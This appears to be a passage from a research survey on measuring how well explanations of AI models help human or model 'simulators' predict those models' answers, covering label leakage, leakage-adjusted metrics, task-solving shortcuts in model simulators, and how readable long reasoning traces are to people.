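3. Count the explanation as leaking if the simulator predicts the answer correctly from the explanation alone.
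4. Calculate the explanation gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations.
5. Average the two gains, giving each group the same weight.

Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| Explanations | Questions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | +25 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 | 8 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 70 | 88 | +18 points |

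The ordinary gain is 18 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is (25 − 10) ÷ 2 = 7.5 points. Weighting the two groups equally keeps the 80 leaking explanations from dominating the result. It also makes the score less stable, since one changed prediction in the smaller group moves it by 2.5 points.

Adjusting for leakage reversed the ranking on CommonsenseQA. The simulator was right 92.3% of the time with explanations that one system wrote after choosing its answer, and 90.1% of the time with explanations written by people. After the adjustment, the system's explanations scored −1.3 points and the human explanations scored 14.7.

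The test for leakage is crude. With three answer options, a simulator that learns nothing from the explanation will still guess right a third of the time, so the test counts some uninformative explanations as leaking. It also counts explanations whose reasons are good enough to settle the answer. The non-leaking group contains only explanations from which the simulator guessed the wrong answer, so many of them are likely to mislead it even when it also sees the question.

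### How the trained simulator compared with people

Three of the researchers took the simulator's role on 600 items. For each item, one saw only the question, another saw only the explanation, and the third saw both. They agreed with T5 on whether the explanation leaked the answer for 468 items (kappa = 0.50). In most of the disagreements, the person could tell the answer from the explanation and T5 could not.

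They agreed much less about whether an explanation helped. In the table below, "helped" means the prediction was wrong without the explanation and right with it, and "hurt" means the reverse.

| | People hurt | People unaffected | People helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 hurt | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| T5 unaffected | 29 | 278 | 49 |
| T5 helped | 5 | 104 | 50 |

T5 and the people fall into the same category on 351 items, with a kappa of only 0.18. Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, 50 also helped people. Hase and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.53 for leakage and 0.29 for the effect of the explanation, and treat both as support for using the model.

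The design probably understates how well T5 and people agreed on an explanation's effect. Different people made the predictions with and without the explanation, so any difference between those people counts as an effect of the explanation. T5 had also trained on the target model's answers, while the people had no training. Even so, these results support using T5 to detect leaks much more strongly than using it to measure how much an explanation helps a person.

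Hase and colleagues also asked online workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5. The ratings did not track the leakage-adjusted score. The best predictor of a rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

### Later tests of the metrics

Among the metrics that followed, RQ measures how much an explanation helps a trained model predict the correct answer, but it doesn't correct for leakage. *REV* (2022) measures what an explanation adds to a plain restatement of the question and answer. Two later papers tested such metrics on explanations whose quality was known in advance, but the papers disagreed about what score a bare answer should get.

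*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) sets three requirements for a metric. The metric should give its highest score when the explanation is just the target model's answer. Its score should change when the meaning of that answer changes, but not when only the wording does. The score should also not depend on how well the target model performs its task.

Chan and colleagues' first requirement is that a metric do what Hase and colleagues tried to prevent. Chan and colleagues were testing whether a metric can detect consistency between an explanation and an answer, and they treated leakage as a separate issue. A metric that corrected perfectly for leakage would fail their first requirement, so passing it is no evidence that a metric distinguishes reasons from restatements of the answer.

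None of the existing metrics met all three requirements. Chan and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, the general training on large amounts of text before a simulator learns the task. On SNLI, seeing the target model's answer raised a pretrained simulator's accuracy by only 9 points, compared with 55 for a simulator without pretraining. Part of that difference is probably because a pretrained simulator can already predict most of the answers from the question alone, which leaves less room for improvement. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that only states the answer gets the top score while revealing very little about reasoning, and they recommend moving beyond such metrics.

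Jiang and colleagues took the opposite view of leakage. They argue that a good metric should score reasons about equally with and without the answer attached, and should score bare answers and restatements much lower. Their own metric, RORA, tries to achieve this by training a reader to ignore leaks:

1. A very simple model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Because it is too simple to follow the reasoning, the words it relies on most are probably leaks.
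2. Another model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False", while the reasons stay mostly the same.
3. The reader trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that works in one version but not in the others.
4. The score is the average increase in the log-probability of the correct answer, compared with a reader that sees no explanation.

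| Metric | Reasons | Reasons and answer | Restatement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| Leakage-adjusted simulatability | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA without steps 1–3 | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

These StrategyQA scores are on different scales, so they are comparable only within a row. Every metric except the full version of RORA scored restatements above real reasons. Leakage-adjusted simulatability is undefined in two columns because every explanation there leaks the answer, leaving no non-leaking group to average.

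RORA also ranked four language models' explanations in the same order as human raters did, with GPT-4's first. RQ produced the same order, so the ranking does not show that correcting for leakage brought the scores closer to human ratings. For individual explanations, RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV's.

However, the raters judged how much new information an explanation contained and didn't predict anything. RORA's reader predicts the correct answer, which may differ from the target model's, and it has learned to ignore words that a person would notice at once. RORA may measure the reasons in an explanation well, but it doesn't simulate a human reader.

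### What counterfactuals change

Chen and colleagues cite leakage as one reason for testing explanations on counterfactuals. The explanation "The answer is True" gives no information about the target model's answer to a different question. Under their rules, a simulator who saw only that explanation would usually have to decline to guess. In the newer tests by Mayne and colleagues and by Hong and Roth, the simulator already knows the target model's original answer, so repeating it in the explanation adds no information.

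Leaks can still occur if the explanation also answers the new question. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu et al., 2023) includes follow-up questions that show how this could happen. One original question is whether the Moscow Kremlin could fit inside Disneyland, and the explanation gives their areas as 68 and 85 acres. The follow-up is whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. A reader can answer it from the two numbers without learning how the target model reasons, and the reader's prediction will be right whenever the model gets this easy comparison right.

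Whether this is leakage is debatable. The areas are part of a real argument, and a person could use them as easily as a model could. The risk is greatest when a language model writes the counterfactuals with the explanation in its prompt, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, because some of the new questions may ask only for facts the explanation already states.

Chen and colleagues' second score, generality, partly guards against this. It is one minus the average similarity between the counterfactuals that an explanation makes predictable. If an explanation supports predictions only on near copies of one question, its generality is low even if all the predictions are right. But an explanation can still state the answers to a varied set of questions outright.

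Hiding the names of the possible answers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that an explanation can reveal which hidden name belongs to which label, and so raise the score on new inputs too.

Joshi and colleagues also tested people on follow-up questions, but the participants gave their own answers instead of predicting a model's. Explanations that had corrected people's answers to the original question also helped them answer the follow-up questions, while unhelpful explanations sometimes misled them. Only 18% of the machine-written explanations for StrategyQA corrected a wrong answer to the original question.

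The researchers then had a language model answer the follow-up questions in place of people. How much an explanation improved this model's answers tracked its usefulness to people better than the accuracy of the model that wrote the explanation did. Accuracy was almost unrelated to usefulness (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1), so it was easy to beat. The result still suggests that follow-up questions are a better basis for an automated test than the question already explained.

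### The same text for different readers

Even when an explanation doesn't leak the answer, testing it on a model can overstate how much it helps people if a model can use it better than a person can. The extreme case is Chen and colleagues' example of a printout of the target model's weights. The model could reproduce every answer from the printout, but a person couldn't use it to predict any of them.

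The theory behind RORA expresses this difference mathematically by measuring information relative to a group of readers with limited abilities:

usable information = lowest average loss without the explanation − lowest average loss with it

The loss on a question is −ln(p), where p is the probability the reader gives the right answer. "Lowest" means the best result that any reader in the group could achieve. Suppose that, without an explanation, both people and models give the right answer a probability of 0.5. If an explanation raises this to 0.9 for models and 0.55 for people, the models gain ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.59 and the people gain ln(0.55 ÷ 0.5) = 0.10, so the same text contains about six times as much usable information for the models. A score from a model simulator estimates only the models' gain.

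An experiment by Chan and colleagues shows that writing an explanation in an unfamiliar form can stop people from using its reasons but not from using an answer it leaks. Five people predicted a target model's answers to 50 multiple-choice questions, first in ordinary English and then in a cipher that replaced each letter with the next one, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The cipher preserved all the information, but people's average confidence when reading the target model's explanations fell from 3.06 to 1.82 on a four-point scale. When the "explanation" was just the target model's answer, their confidence did not fall (3.41 in English and 3.44 in the cipher), presumably because they could match the coded answer to one of the coded options without understanding either.

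### Long reasoning texts

Many current models write a long reasoning text before they answer, and researchers often use it as an explanation. The text is in ordinary language, but it can be repetitive and change direction often.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people each to rate one of four kinds of reasoning text for questions about when events happened.

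| Text | "I understood the reasoning" (1–5) | Mental demand (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by the model DeepSeek R1 | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of that reasoning | 4.55 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 4.27 | 2.92 |
| Correct reasoning generated by a program | 4.56 | 2.31 |

They also trained four small language models on each kind of text. DeepSeek R1's reasoning, which people found hardest to follow, gave the best results for three of the four models. The program's correct reasoning, which people rated highest, was among the worst for training.

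This is suggestive, but training on a text and rating it both differ from using it to make a prediction. A model simulator might predict better with the full reasoning and people with a summary, but Bhambri and colleagues did not test this.

A text that is easy for a weaker model is not necessarily easy for people. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how legible a reasoning text is partly by whether a weaker language model can pick it up midway and continue it successfully. The paper notes that wordy reasoning burdens both weak models and human readers, but leaves open whether both struggle with the same texts.

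### How people misread reasoning

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of a reasoning text influence what the model writes next. They used reasoning by DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B about easy school math problems. For a chosen sentence, they deleted each earlier sentence in turn and had the model write the chosen sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

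Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions of this kind. They saw the reasoning, the chosen sentence and four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the chosen one. They also saw how the chosen sentence would begin without the sentence that had influenced it.

In one example, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the chosen sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although a natural guess is the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint. The original problem also gives the length, so the model could still find it there after that sentence is deleted.

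People chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. No one scored above 48%, and neither a technical background nor experience with AI made a clear difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right on only 40% of those questions. So a panel of readers can agree on a mistaken account of how the text works.

The average combines very different results for the two models. People were right 38% of the time about DeepSeek R1 but only 21% of the time about Qwen3-32B, which is below chance. With only about 25 questions for each model, these results may reflect the particular questions more than the models' reasoning in general.

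The test also differs from simulation. Deleting a sentence can change the next one without changing the final answer, and both models solved all of these problems. A person might misunderstand how the sentences depend on one another and still predict the target model's answers well. The results give more reason to doubt that the text records how the model reached its answer than to doubt that it helps predict what the model will answer.

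### Can models read it any better?

Models also find it hard to identify the important steps. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) define a step's importance by how much it changes the chance that the target model will reach its eventual answer:

importance = chance after the step − chance before it

The researchers estimated the target model's chance of reaching its eventual answer from a given point by having it continue from there 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences saying it might have made a mistake, and they look equally important to a reader. The first did not change the chance, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%, because that check uncovered a wrong sign in a coordinate.

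Four language models then rated the importance of each step from the text alone. The larger models did better than chance, but even the best one scored far below the limit set by measurement uncertainty. Training on measured examples helped, especially when the target model's final answer was wrong. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important in responses with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in responses with right answers. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than the steps that lead to a correct solution.

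These two studies differ too much to show whether models read reasoning better than people do or equally badly. Levy and colleagues looked for effects on the next sentence, while Du and colleagues looked for effects on the final answer. The people chose among four sentences, one of which was always correct, whereas the models had to search whole texts in which only about 2% of the steps mattered. The trained models had also learned from many measured examples, while the people had seen none.

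*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) compares human and language-model labels for reasoning texts written by models that were checking solutions to problems. Each label recorded whether the checker had solved the problem itself or followed the given steps. The human and model labels matched on 73 of 100 texts, which would be a kappa of 0.46 if the two answers were equally common. This agreement shows that a person and a model describe a text similarly, but not that they would make the same predictions from it.

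None of these studies directly compared people and language models by asking both to predict the target model's answers to new questions, with and without the same long reasoning texts. An easier first step would be to give language models the same 50 questions that Levy and colleagues gave people. This would show whether models choose the right sentences more often than people do and whether they choose the same wrong ones.

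## Can a model simulator predict well without using the explanation?

A language model can predict well without using the explanation by answering the new question itself and reporting that answer as its prediction. This task-solving shortcut works whenever the target model gives the same answer. In a 2026 study, four open-weight simulators mostly made the same predictions about a set of text classifiers whether or not they saw explanations. An earlier attempt to block the shortcut hid the names of the classes, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing them. Neither result shows that people would make better use of the explanations, since people can also recognize a positive film review without one.

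### How the shortcut affects a score

Suppose the target model is right on a share t of the test items. A simulator matches it on a share a of the items that the target gets right, and on a share b of the items that it gets wrong. Then

simulation accuracy = t × a + (1 − t) × b

A simulator that always gives the correct answer matches the target whenever the target is right and never when it is wrong, so its simulation accuracy equals the target's own accuracy. If the target is right 95% of the time, this simulator scores 0.95 without having learned anything about the target. Subtracting the no-explanation baseline removes that 0.95 from the explanation's score, but then even a perfect explanation can add only 0.05. The most informative items are the ones the target gets wrong, and an ordinary test set contains few of them.

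Hase and colleagues warned in 2020 that we can't judge an explanation by a simulator's success if the simulator could have guessed the target's answer from the question alone. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) notes that the same problem arises with people, because it is hard to ensure that they predict from the explanation and not from their knowledge of the world.

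Designers of human studies have dealt with this through their choice of test items. Hase and Bansal balanced theirs, because otherwise a student who labeled every film review correctly would have scored about 81%, the classifier's own accuracy. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* used the task of telling fake hotel reviews from real ones. People get only about 60% right, compared with 88% and 90% for the study's two classifiers, so the participants' own opinions could not help them much.

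### How ConSim tests explanations

ConSim (Poché et al., 2025) tests explanations of text classifiers. In one task, the classifier predicts a person's profession from a short biography. The classifier converts the text into internal numbers before choosing a class, and "concept" methods search those numbers for recurring patterns. ConSim describes each pattern by the five words that activate it most strongly, or by a label from a list that another model wrote. It also shows how much each pattern counts for or against each class.

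The test has three phases:

1. In the initial phase, the simulator sees a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. In the learning phase, it sees 20 texts with the classifier's labels. Some versions add the concepts behind each label.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the labels of 20 new texts, for which it gets no explanations.

Some versions omit the learning phase. In the printed example, one concept that counts towards "dentist" has the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth". A simulator that already knows how to do the task hardly needs this concept. Another has "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india", which suggests that this classifier leans towards "dentist" when a biography contains Indian names and places. This concept would help the simulator, because nobody could work out that tendency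 from knowing what dentists do.

Scores from different settings are not comparable, because predicting one of ten professions is harder than predicting one of two sentiments. Poché and colleagues therefore ranked the explanation methods with Copeland's method, a voting rule. Each setting, a combination of dataset, classifier, prompt and other choices, is a ballot that ranks the methods by simulation accuracy. A method beats a rival if it scores higher in at least half of the settings, with ties counting as half a win, and its final rank depends on how many rivals it beats. With GPT-4o-mini as simulator, non-negative matrix factorization came first, while PCA and SVD ranked below prompts with no explanation.

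The rule makes results from very different settings comparable, but it doesn't account for the size of the differences. A method beats its rival if it is better in most settings, whether by one point or by thirty.

GPT-4o-mini could do the classification tasks nearly as well as the classifiers it was meant to predict. When it saw the real class names, its scores were about the same with and without explanations, and Poché and colleagues suspected that it "shortcuts the task and ignores concepts". The prompt may have encouraged this. It began with "You are a classifier", and GPT-4o-mini was asked for the class of each text without being told that the aim was to predict another model's labels.

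To fix this, they replaced the class names with neutral labels, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". A simulator may still recognize a surgeon's biography, but it can work out the right label only from the examples or the explanations. With neutral labels, explanations clearly raised GPT-4o-mini's scores.

### Four simulators with the class names visible

In 2026, Poché and colleagues returned to the problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used six datasets: two of film reviews (IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes), two of short texts labeled by emotion (Emotion and GoEmotions), one of news stories labeled by topic (AG News), and the biographies (BIOS). GoEmotions and BIOS have 28 classes each, so the researchers picked groups of three classes that the target model often confuses, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. The target models were existing classifiers, one for each dataset.

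The study compared three families of explanation. Concepts work as in ConSim. Attributions score the importance of each word in a text. Rationales are short justifications in plain language, written here by a separate language model because the classifiers can't generate text. The main comparison used the highest-ranked method from each family: a sparse autoencoder for concepts, LIME for attributions and the small model Qwen3.5-2B for rationales.

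The four simulators were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. All have at most 15 billion parameters, and none wrote out reasoning before answering. Each test used 40 texts, 20 as examples and 20 for prediction. The target model had labeled half of the 40 correctly and half wrongly. The researchers drew 50 such sets for each dataset or group of classes.

The simplest prompt contained only the task description and the class names. A second prompt added the 20 examples with the target model's labels. The researchers compared each prompt containing explanations with whichever of these two was otherwise identical.

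| Simulator | Concepts (three prompts) | Attributions | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | higher in all three | higher | no clear difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | higher in two | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Phi-4 | higher in all three | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | lower in two | lower | lower |

The table counts only statistically significant differences in simulation accuracy, and these were small. For the first three simulators, average accuracy was between about 0.64 and 0.68 whichever prompt they received, and concepts generally added one to three points. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four, did worse with most of the explanations.

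Overall, the concept methods still ranked in roughly the same order as in ConSim, with PCA and SVD again near the bottom. But when the class names were visible, the top method beat each rival in only 60% to 66% of comparisons, and its average score was only 0.013 to 0.018 higher. A developer who saw only the ranking would not know the lead was this small.

### Scoring 0.7 from the class names alone

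With the barest prompt, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They had seen no explanation and none of the target model's predictions. Because the target was right on half of the texts, the formula for simulation accuracy becomes

0.7 = 0.5 × a + 0.5 × b, so b = 1.4 − a

The share a cannot exceed 1, so b is at least 0.4. Even a simulator that matched every one of the target's right answers must also have given the same wrong label on 40% of its mistakes. If it matched only 90% of the right answers, it must have shared half of the mistakes. (The split between examples and test texts was random, so a single test could contain more or fewer than ten mistakes, but this evens out over many draws.)

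A simulator that always gave the correct label would have scored only 0.5, so the shortcut must involve more than knowing the right answer. The simulator gives its own answer, which is often wrong in the same way as the target's. Some texts would mislead almost any reader, such as the biography of a physician that dwells on time in the operating room. Some of the dataset's labels may also be mistaken, in which case a simulator and a target that both read the text sensibly would be marked wrong. In both cases, the simulator can match the target without knowing anything about it.

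On the IMDB film reviews, the simulators' answers matched the true sentiment nearly 100% of the time, whichever prompt they received. They agreed with the target model only 45% to 53% of the time, which is about chance. Without the balancing, the same behavior would have looked like excellent simulation.

This is the study's clearest case of task solving, but it doesn't prove that the simulators weren't simulating the target. They saw 20 reviews with the target's labels, and about half of those labels were wrong. Unless the examples or explanations indicated which new reviews the target would get wrong, no strategy could be expected to beat 50% on a balanced two-class test, so predicting the true sentiment would be as good as any other.

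### Other signs of the shortcut

Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 made the same prediction about 85% of the time, as one would expect if each classified the text competently without using the explanation. They might also agree if all three used the explanations equally well, so comparing prompts is more informative. Any two prompts led to the same prediction in 77% to 90% of cases, even when one was the most minimal prompt. At least a tenth of the predictions differed, but the average scores barely changed, so new errors offset most of the improvements.

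The content of the concepts also made little difference. For the group of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder's main concept for "dentist" had words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". SVD's main concept had "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", and counted against "dentist". SVD's concept is nearly useless as a description of a dentist, yet Qwen-3.5-9B's average score was 0.712 with both methods. If a simulator already has information about dentists, a sensible description adds little, and the simulator can ignore a poor one.

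Poché and colleagues then changed the prompt, asking the simulator to reproduce a classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree". Scores generally went down, although the examples and explanations stayed the same.

One possible reason is that the simulators changed some of their own answers without knowing where the target's answers differed. For example, if a simulator with an accuracy of 0.70 on a two-class task reverses a randomly chosen tenth of its predictions, its expected accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66. An instruction to imitate the target gives the simulator no information about the target. Several other studies, including Hong and Roth's, rely on a similar instruction to keep simulators from giving their own answers, and this result suggests that the instruction may not be enough.

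Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where the simulators had to separate anger from annoyance and neutral comments, or admiration from approval and caring. These classes are hard to tell apart, and the target model itself had an F1 score of only 0.54 (F1 combines how many members of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class). Without explanations, the simulators also scored lower here than elsewhere. This pattern fits the shortcut hypothesis, that explanations matter more when a simulator's own answer poorly predicts the target model's. It could also arise simply because a low baseline leaves more room for improvement.

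### Winning by naming the class

The neutral labels in ConSim were meant to prevent the shortcut. To test whether they do, Poché and colleagues created an "explanation" with no information about the target model. It treats each class as a concept and gives the class's name. When the class names are visible, it just attributes the classifier's choice of "surgeon" to the concept "surgeon". When they are hidden, it reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon".

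| | Class names visible | Neutral labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the class-naming baseline over no explanation | no significant difference (0.002) | 0.138 |
| Position among the concept methods | lower middle | first |

The same text that was useless in one version of the test beat every real concept method in the other. It outperformed the best of them, the sparse autoencoder, by an average of 0.022, a statistically significant difference. This is a form of label leakage, although the explanation never states the target's answer to any test item. The explanation gives the meaning of the labels, so the simulator can go back to classifying each text for itself. The neutral labels therefore add a decoding step but leave the shortcut available.

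The 20 examples also contain clues to the key, but these are poor because about half of the examples show the target model's mistakes. A dentist's biography may appear under the label for surgeons, for instance. An explanation that names the classes clears up this confusion.

Genuine explanations can also reveal which classes the neutral labels stand for. In ConSim's example prompt, the important concepts for nine of the ten professions include the profession's name, and those for the tenth, physician, include "doctors". If "surgeon" became "Class_0", the words "surgeon", "surgery" and "surgical" would still appear beside it. Part of the gain that ConSim measured with neutral labels may therefore have come from decoding the labels, and a method could have ranked highly because its words identified the classes well. Removing the class names from the explanations would not fully solve the problem,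 since synonyms give the same hint.

It is unclear how much of ConSim's ranking depends on this. The methods that did well with neutral labels also tended to do well when the names were visible and there was nothing to decode, but the differences between methods were tiny in that case.

### Would people take the same shortcut?

The 2026 study had no human readers, so it can't show that its simulators behaved differently from people. A person predicting a sentiment classifier's label for a glowing review will probably say "positive", with or without an explanation. If people and models both do this, the task is a poor test of explanations, but the model may still be a fair substitute for a person.

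A model simulator's accuracy can differ from a human reader's when the model answers more questions correctly than the person. Suppose a target model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly. Suppose also that a reader ignores the explanation and reports their own answers, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the target's. The table shows the reader's simulation accuracy for two invented subjects.

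| Subject | Model reader knows the answer | Human reader knows the answer | Model's simulation accuracy | Person's simulation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95% | 95% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Specialist medicine | 95% | 60% | 0.77 | 0.56 |

For example, the model reader and the target are both right on 76% of the questions (0.95 × 0.80) and both wrong on 1% (0.05 × 0.20), so the reader predicts the target's answer 77% of the time without an explanation. If a good explanation raised every reader's accuracy to 85%, the model reader would gain 8 points on both film reviews and medicine, while the person would gain 8 points on film reviews and 29 in medicine. A study with only the model reader would miss most of the benefit to people who don't know the subject.

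Some evidence suggests that people also rely on what they already know. Celar and Byrne's participants predicted better on the familiar subject, alcohol limits. So did the best-matching model in the replication by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues, on which ConSim partly bases its use of model simulators. Both may have done better because they relied on prior knowledge instead of the explanations, although explanations about a familiar subject may also be easier to learn from.

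Hase and Bansal's students, who predicted a classifier's answers on film reviews, provide a rough comparison. Before they saw any explanation, they were right 63% of the time, averaged over the forward and counterfactual tests. None of the five explanation methods clearly improved their accuracy, and the largest estimated gain was 3.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of 11. The students had an advantage over the 2026 simulators in knowing that the researchers had balanced the classifier's right and wrong answers, which gave them a reason to look for its mistakes. The two studies also used different texts and explanations, so the similarly small gains are weak evidence about whether people and models read explanations alike.

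A language model may do well at a task that people find hard, and so predict the target's labels without using the explanation. The fake hotel reviews in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* suited human readers because people can hardly detect them, but trained classifiers can. If a language model can too, it could simply judge the reviews itself, whereas a human reader would have to learn something about the target.

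Research on simulated pupils suggests that asking a model to pretend it knows only what the reader knows is unreliable. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines language models that play schoolchildren with fixed misconceptions so that teachers can practice on them. In three scenarios, 37% to 67% of the models' departures from the assigned profile were displays of knowledge or methods that the child should not have.

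Xu and colleagues then recreated situations in which a simulated pupil had been too competent. In a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat broke the pupil's profile again in 62% of cases when it received a single question, and in 70% to 90% when it also received the preceding conversation. More capable models generally did better, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help. These rates overstate how often this happens in general, because the test used only cases in which a model had already failed. Playing a child is different from predicting another model's answers, but both require a model to set aside a correct answer it could give.

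### Unread explanations or uninformative ones?

Poché and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may also have been small because the concepts, attributions and rationales contained little that the simulators didn't already know. A simulator could then read them carefully and still make nearly the same predictions. The researchers state that their results do not establish that the simulators failed to use the explanations.

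They think it more plausible that the test has a single fault than that three families of explanation each failed separately, because the same pattern appeared with three of the four simulators. But the explanations could also share a fault. Most describe what a class is like or why a label fits a text, and few show where this classifier goes wrong. The rationales came from a model with no access to the classifier's internal workings, so they were unlikely to reveal its quirks.

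The experiment with neutral labels shows that a simulator can use explanations. Qwen-3.5-9B's accuracy rose by an average of 0.138 when it could learn the labels' meanings from an explanation. A general inability to read concepts in a prompt is therefore unlikely to be the reason for its small gains when class names were visible. Either the explanations in that setting contained little that it needed, or it didn't use them because it could easily reach an answer without them.

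Testing simulators with an explanation known to contain useful information about the target's mistakes would help to decide between these possibilities. ALMANACS used a synthetic model for this purpose, but the 2026 study has no equivalent. If simulators ignored a clear statement such as "this classifier labels sarcastic praise as positive", the shortcut would be to blame, but if they used it, the quality of the explanations would be the more likely problem.

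Poché and colleagues also caution that their findings may not extend to larger or better simulators, or to those that reason before answering. They deliberately chose tasks that had almost certainly appeared in the simulators' training data or that the simulators could solve from general knowledge, which makes the simulators especially likely to predict without using the explanation.

Results from other simulators and tasks are more encouraging. Mayne and colleagues found that all five of their simulators predicted the target models' behavior better when given those models' own explanations.

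| Simulator | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The normalized gains here are calculated from the two accuracies. The simulators with the highest baselines gained least, even after normalization, but their gains were still clear. Without explanations, all five simulators often predicted that the target would change its answer on the second question when it gave the same one. Explanations cut the rate of this error from 39% to 20% for Qwen3-32B and from 17% to 12% for Gemini 3 Flash. The questions gave a short profile and asked, for example, whether an employee would soon leave a company or whether a patient had heart disease. Few readers could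 be sure of the correct answer to such a question, let alone the target model's answer, so their own answer was a less reliable substitute for the explanation than it is on a film review.

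## Does it matter which model plays the reader?

A language model that reads another model's explanation may share that model's knowledge, mistakes or way of judging a case. It could then correctly predict the model's answers where a person given the same explanation would predict wrongly. Researchers have measured how similar models' mistakes are, and how scores change when a different model plays the reader. These studies had no human readers, so they don't show how much a model reader's success depends on its resemblance to the model it is predicting.

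### The pig that isn't an omnivore

Chen and colleagues raise the problem with one of their examples. The explanation is "omnivores can use chopsticks" and the counterfactual question is whether pigs can use chopsticks. Suppose the target model wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores. It may answer no without contradicting its explanation. A person knows that pigs are omnivores, so they predict yes and are wrong. A model simulator that misclassifies pigs in the same way may correctly predict no, or it may decline to guess because the explanation covers only omnivores. In both cases its simulation precision is higher than the person's, because declined questions don't count toward precision.

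Chen and colleagues told people to fill in missing facts from human knowledge, since finding out what the target model believes about each one would take too long. They also say that people remain the standard when a language model does the predicting. But a language model given the same instruction can only fill in those facts from what it has learned, including its errors.

A made-up example shows the possible effect. Suppose every counterfactual depends on one fact that the explanation leaves out. The target always follows its explanation, but it gets the fact wrong in 10% of cases, and each error reverses its answer. A person who knows all the facts correctly predicts 90% of the answers. A model simulator that shares 60% of the target's errors and makes no others correctly predicts 96%. The explanations are the same, so the extra 6 points come from the choice of reader.

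Subtracting the no-explanation baseline doesn't remove this advantage. Without the explanation, a person and a model would probably both say that pigs can't use chopsticks, and both would be right. The explanation then leads the person to a wrong prediction but doesn't change the model's, so the gain is negative for the person and zero for the model.

Choosing different counterfactuals can reduce the problem. Mayne and colleagues take theirs from tables of real cases, such as patients or employees, and allow at most two features to differ from the original case. A reader told that age decided the target's answer needs few outside facts to predict its answer about an older patient. The reader may still give age the same weight as the target does, even though the explanation never states that weight.

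### GPT-4 reads its own explanations

In Chen and colleagues' main experiments on the preference data, GPT-4 was both a target and the only simulator, so it scored its own explanations as well as GPT-3.5's. On StrategyQA, people scored both models' explanations.

| Dataset and reader | Type of explanation | Precision for GPT-3.5 | Precision for GPT-4 | GPT-4's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
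| StrategyQA, people | step-by-step reasoning | 77.3% | 81.1% | 3.8 |
| | written after the answer | 76.8% | 83.9% | 7.1 |
| Preference data, GPT-4 | step-by-step reasoning | 86.3% | 93.0% | 6.7 |
| | written after the answer | 85.2% | 91.5% | 6.3 |

GPT-4's average lead was 5.5 points with human readers on StrategyQA and 6.5 points with GPT-4 as the reader on the preference data. The lead would be larger with GPT-4 as the reader if GPT-4 were especially good at predicting itself, but the change of task could also explain the difference. People might have found a lead of 2 points on the preference data, in which case using GPT-4 as the reader overstated its lead, or a lead of 10, in which case it understated it. Even within StrategyQA, with human readers throughout, the lead differed by 3.3 points between the two types of explanation.

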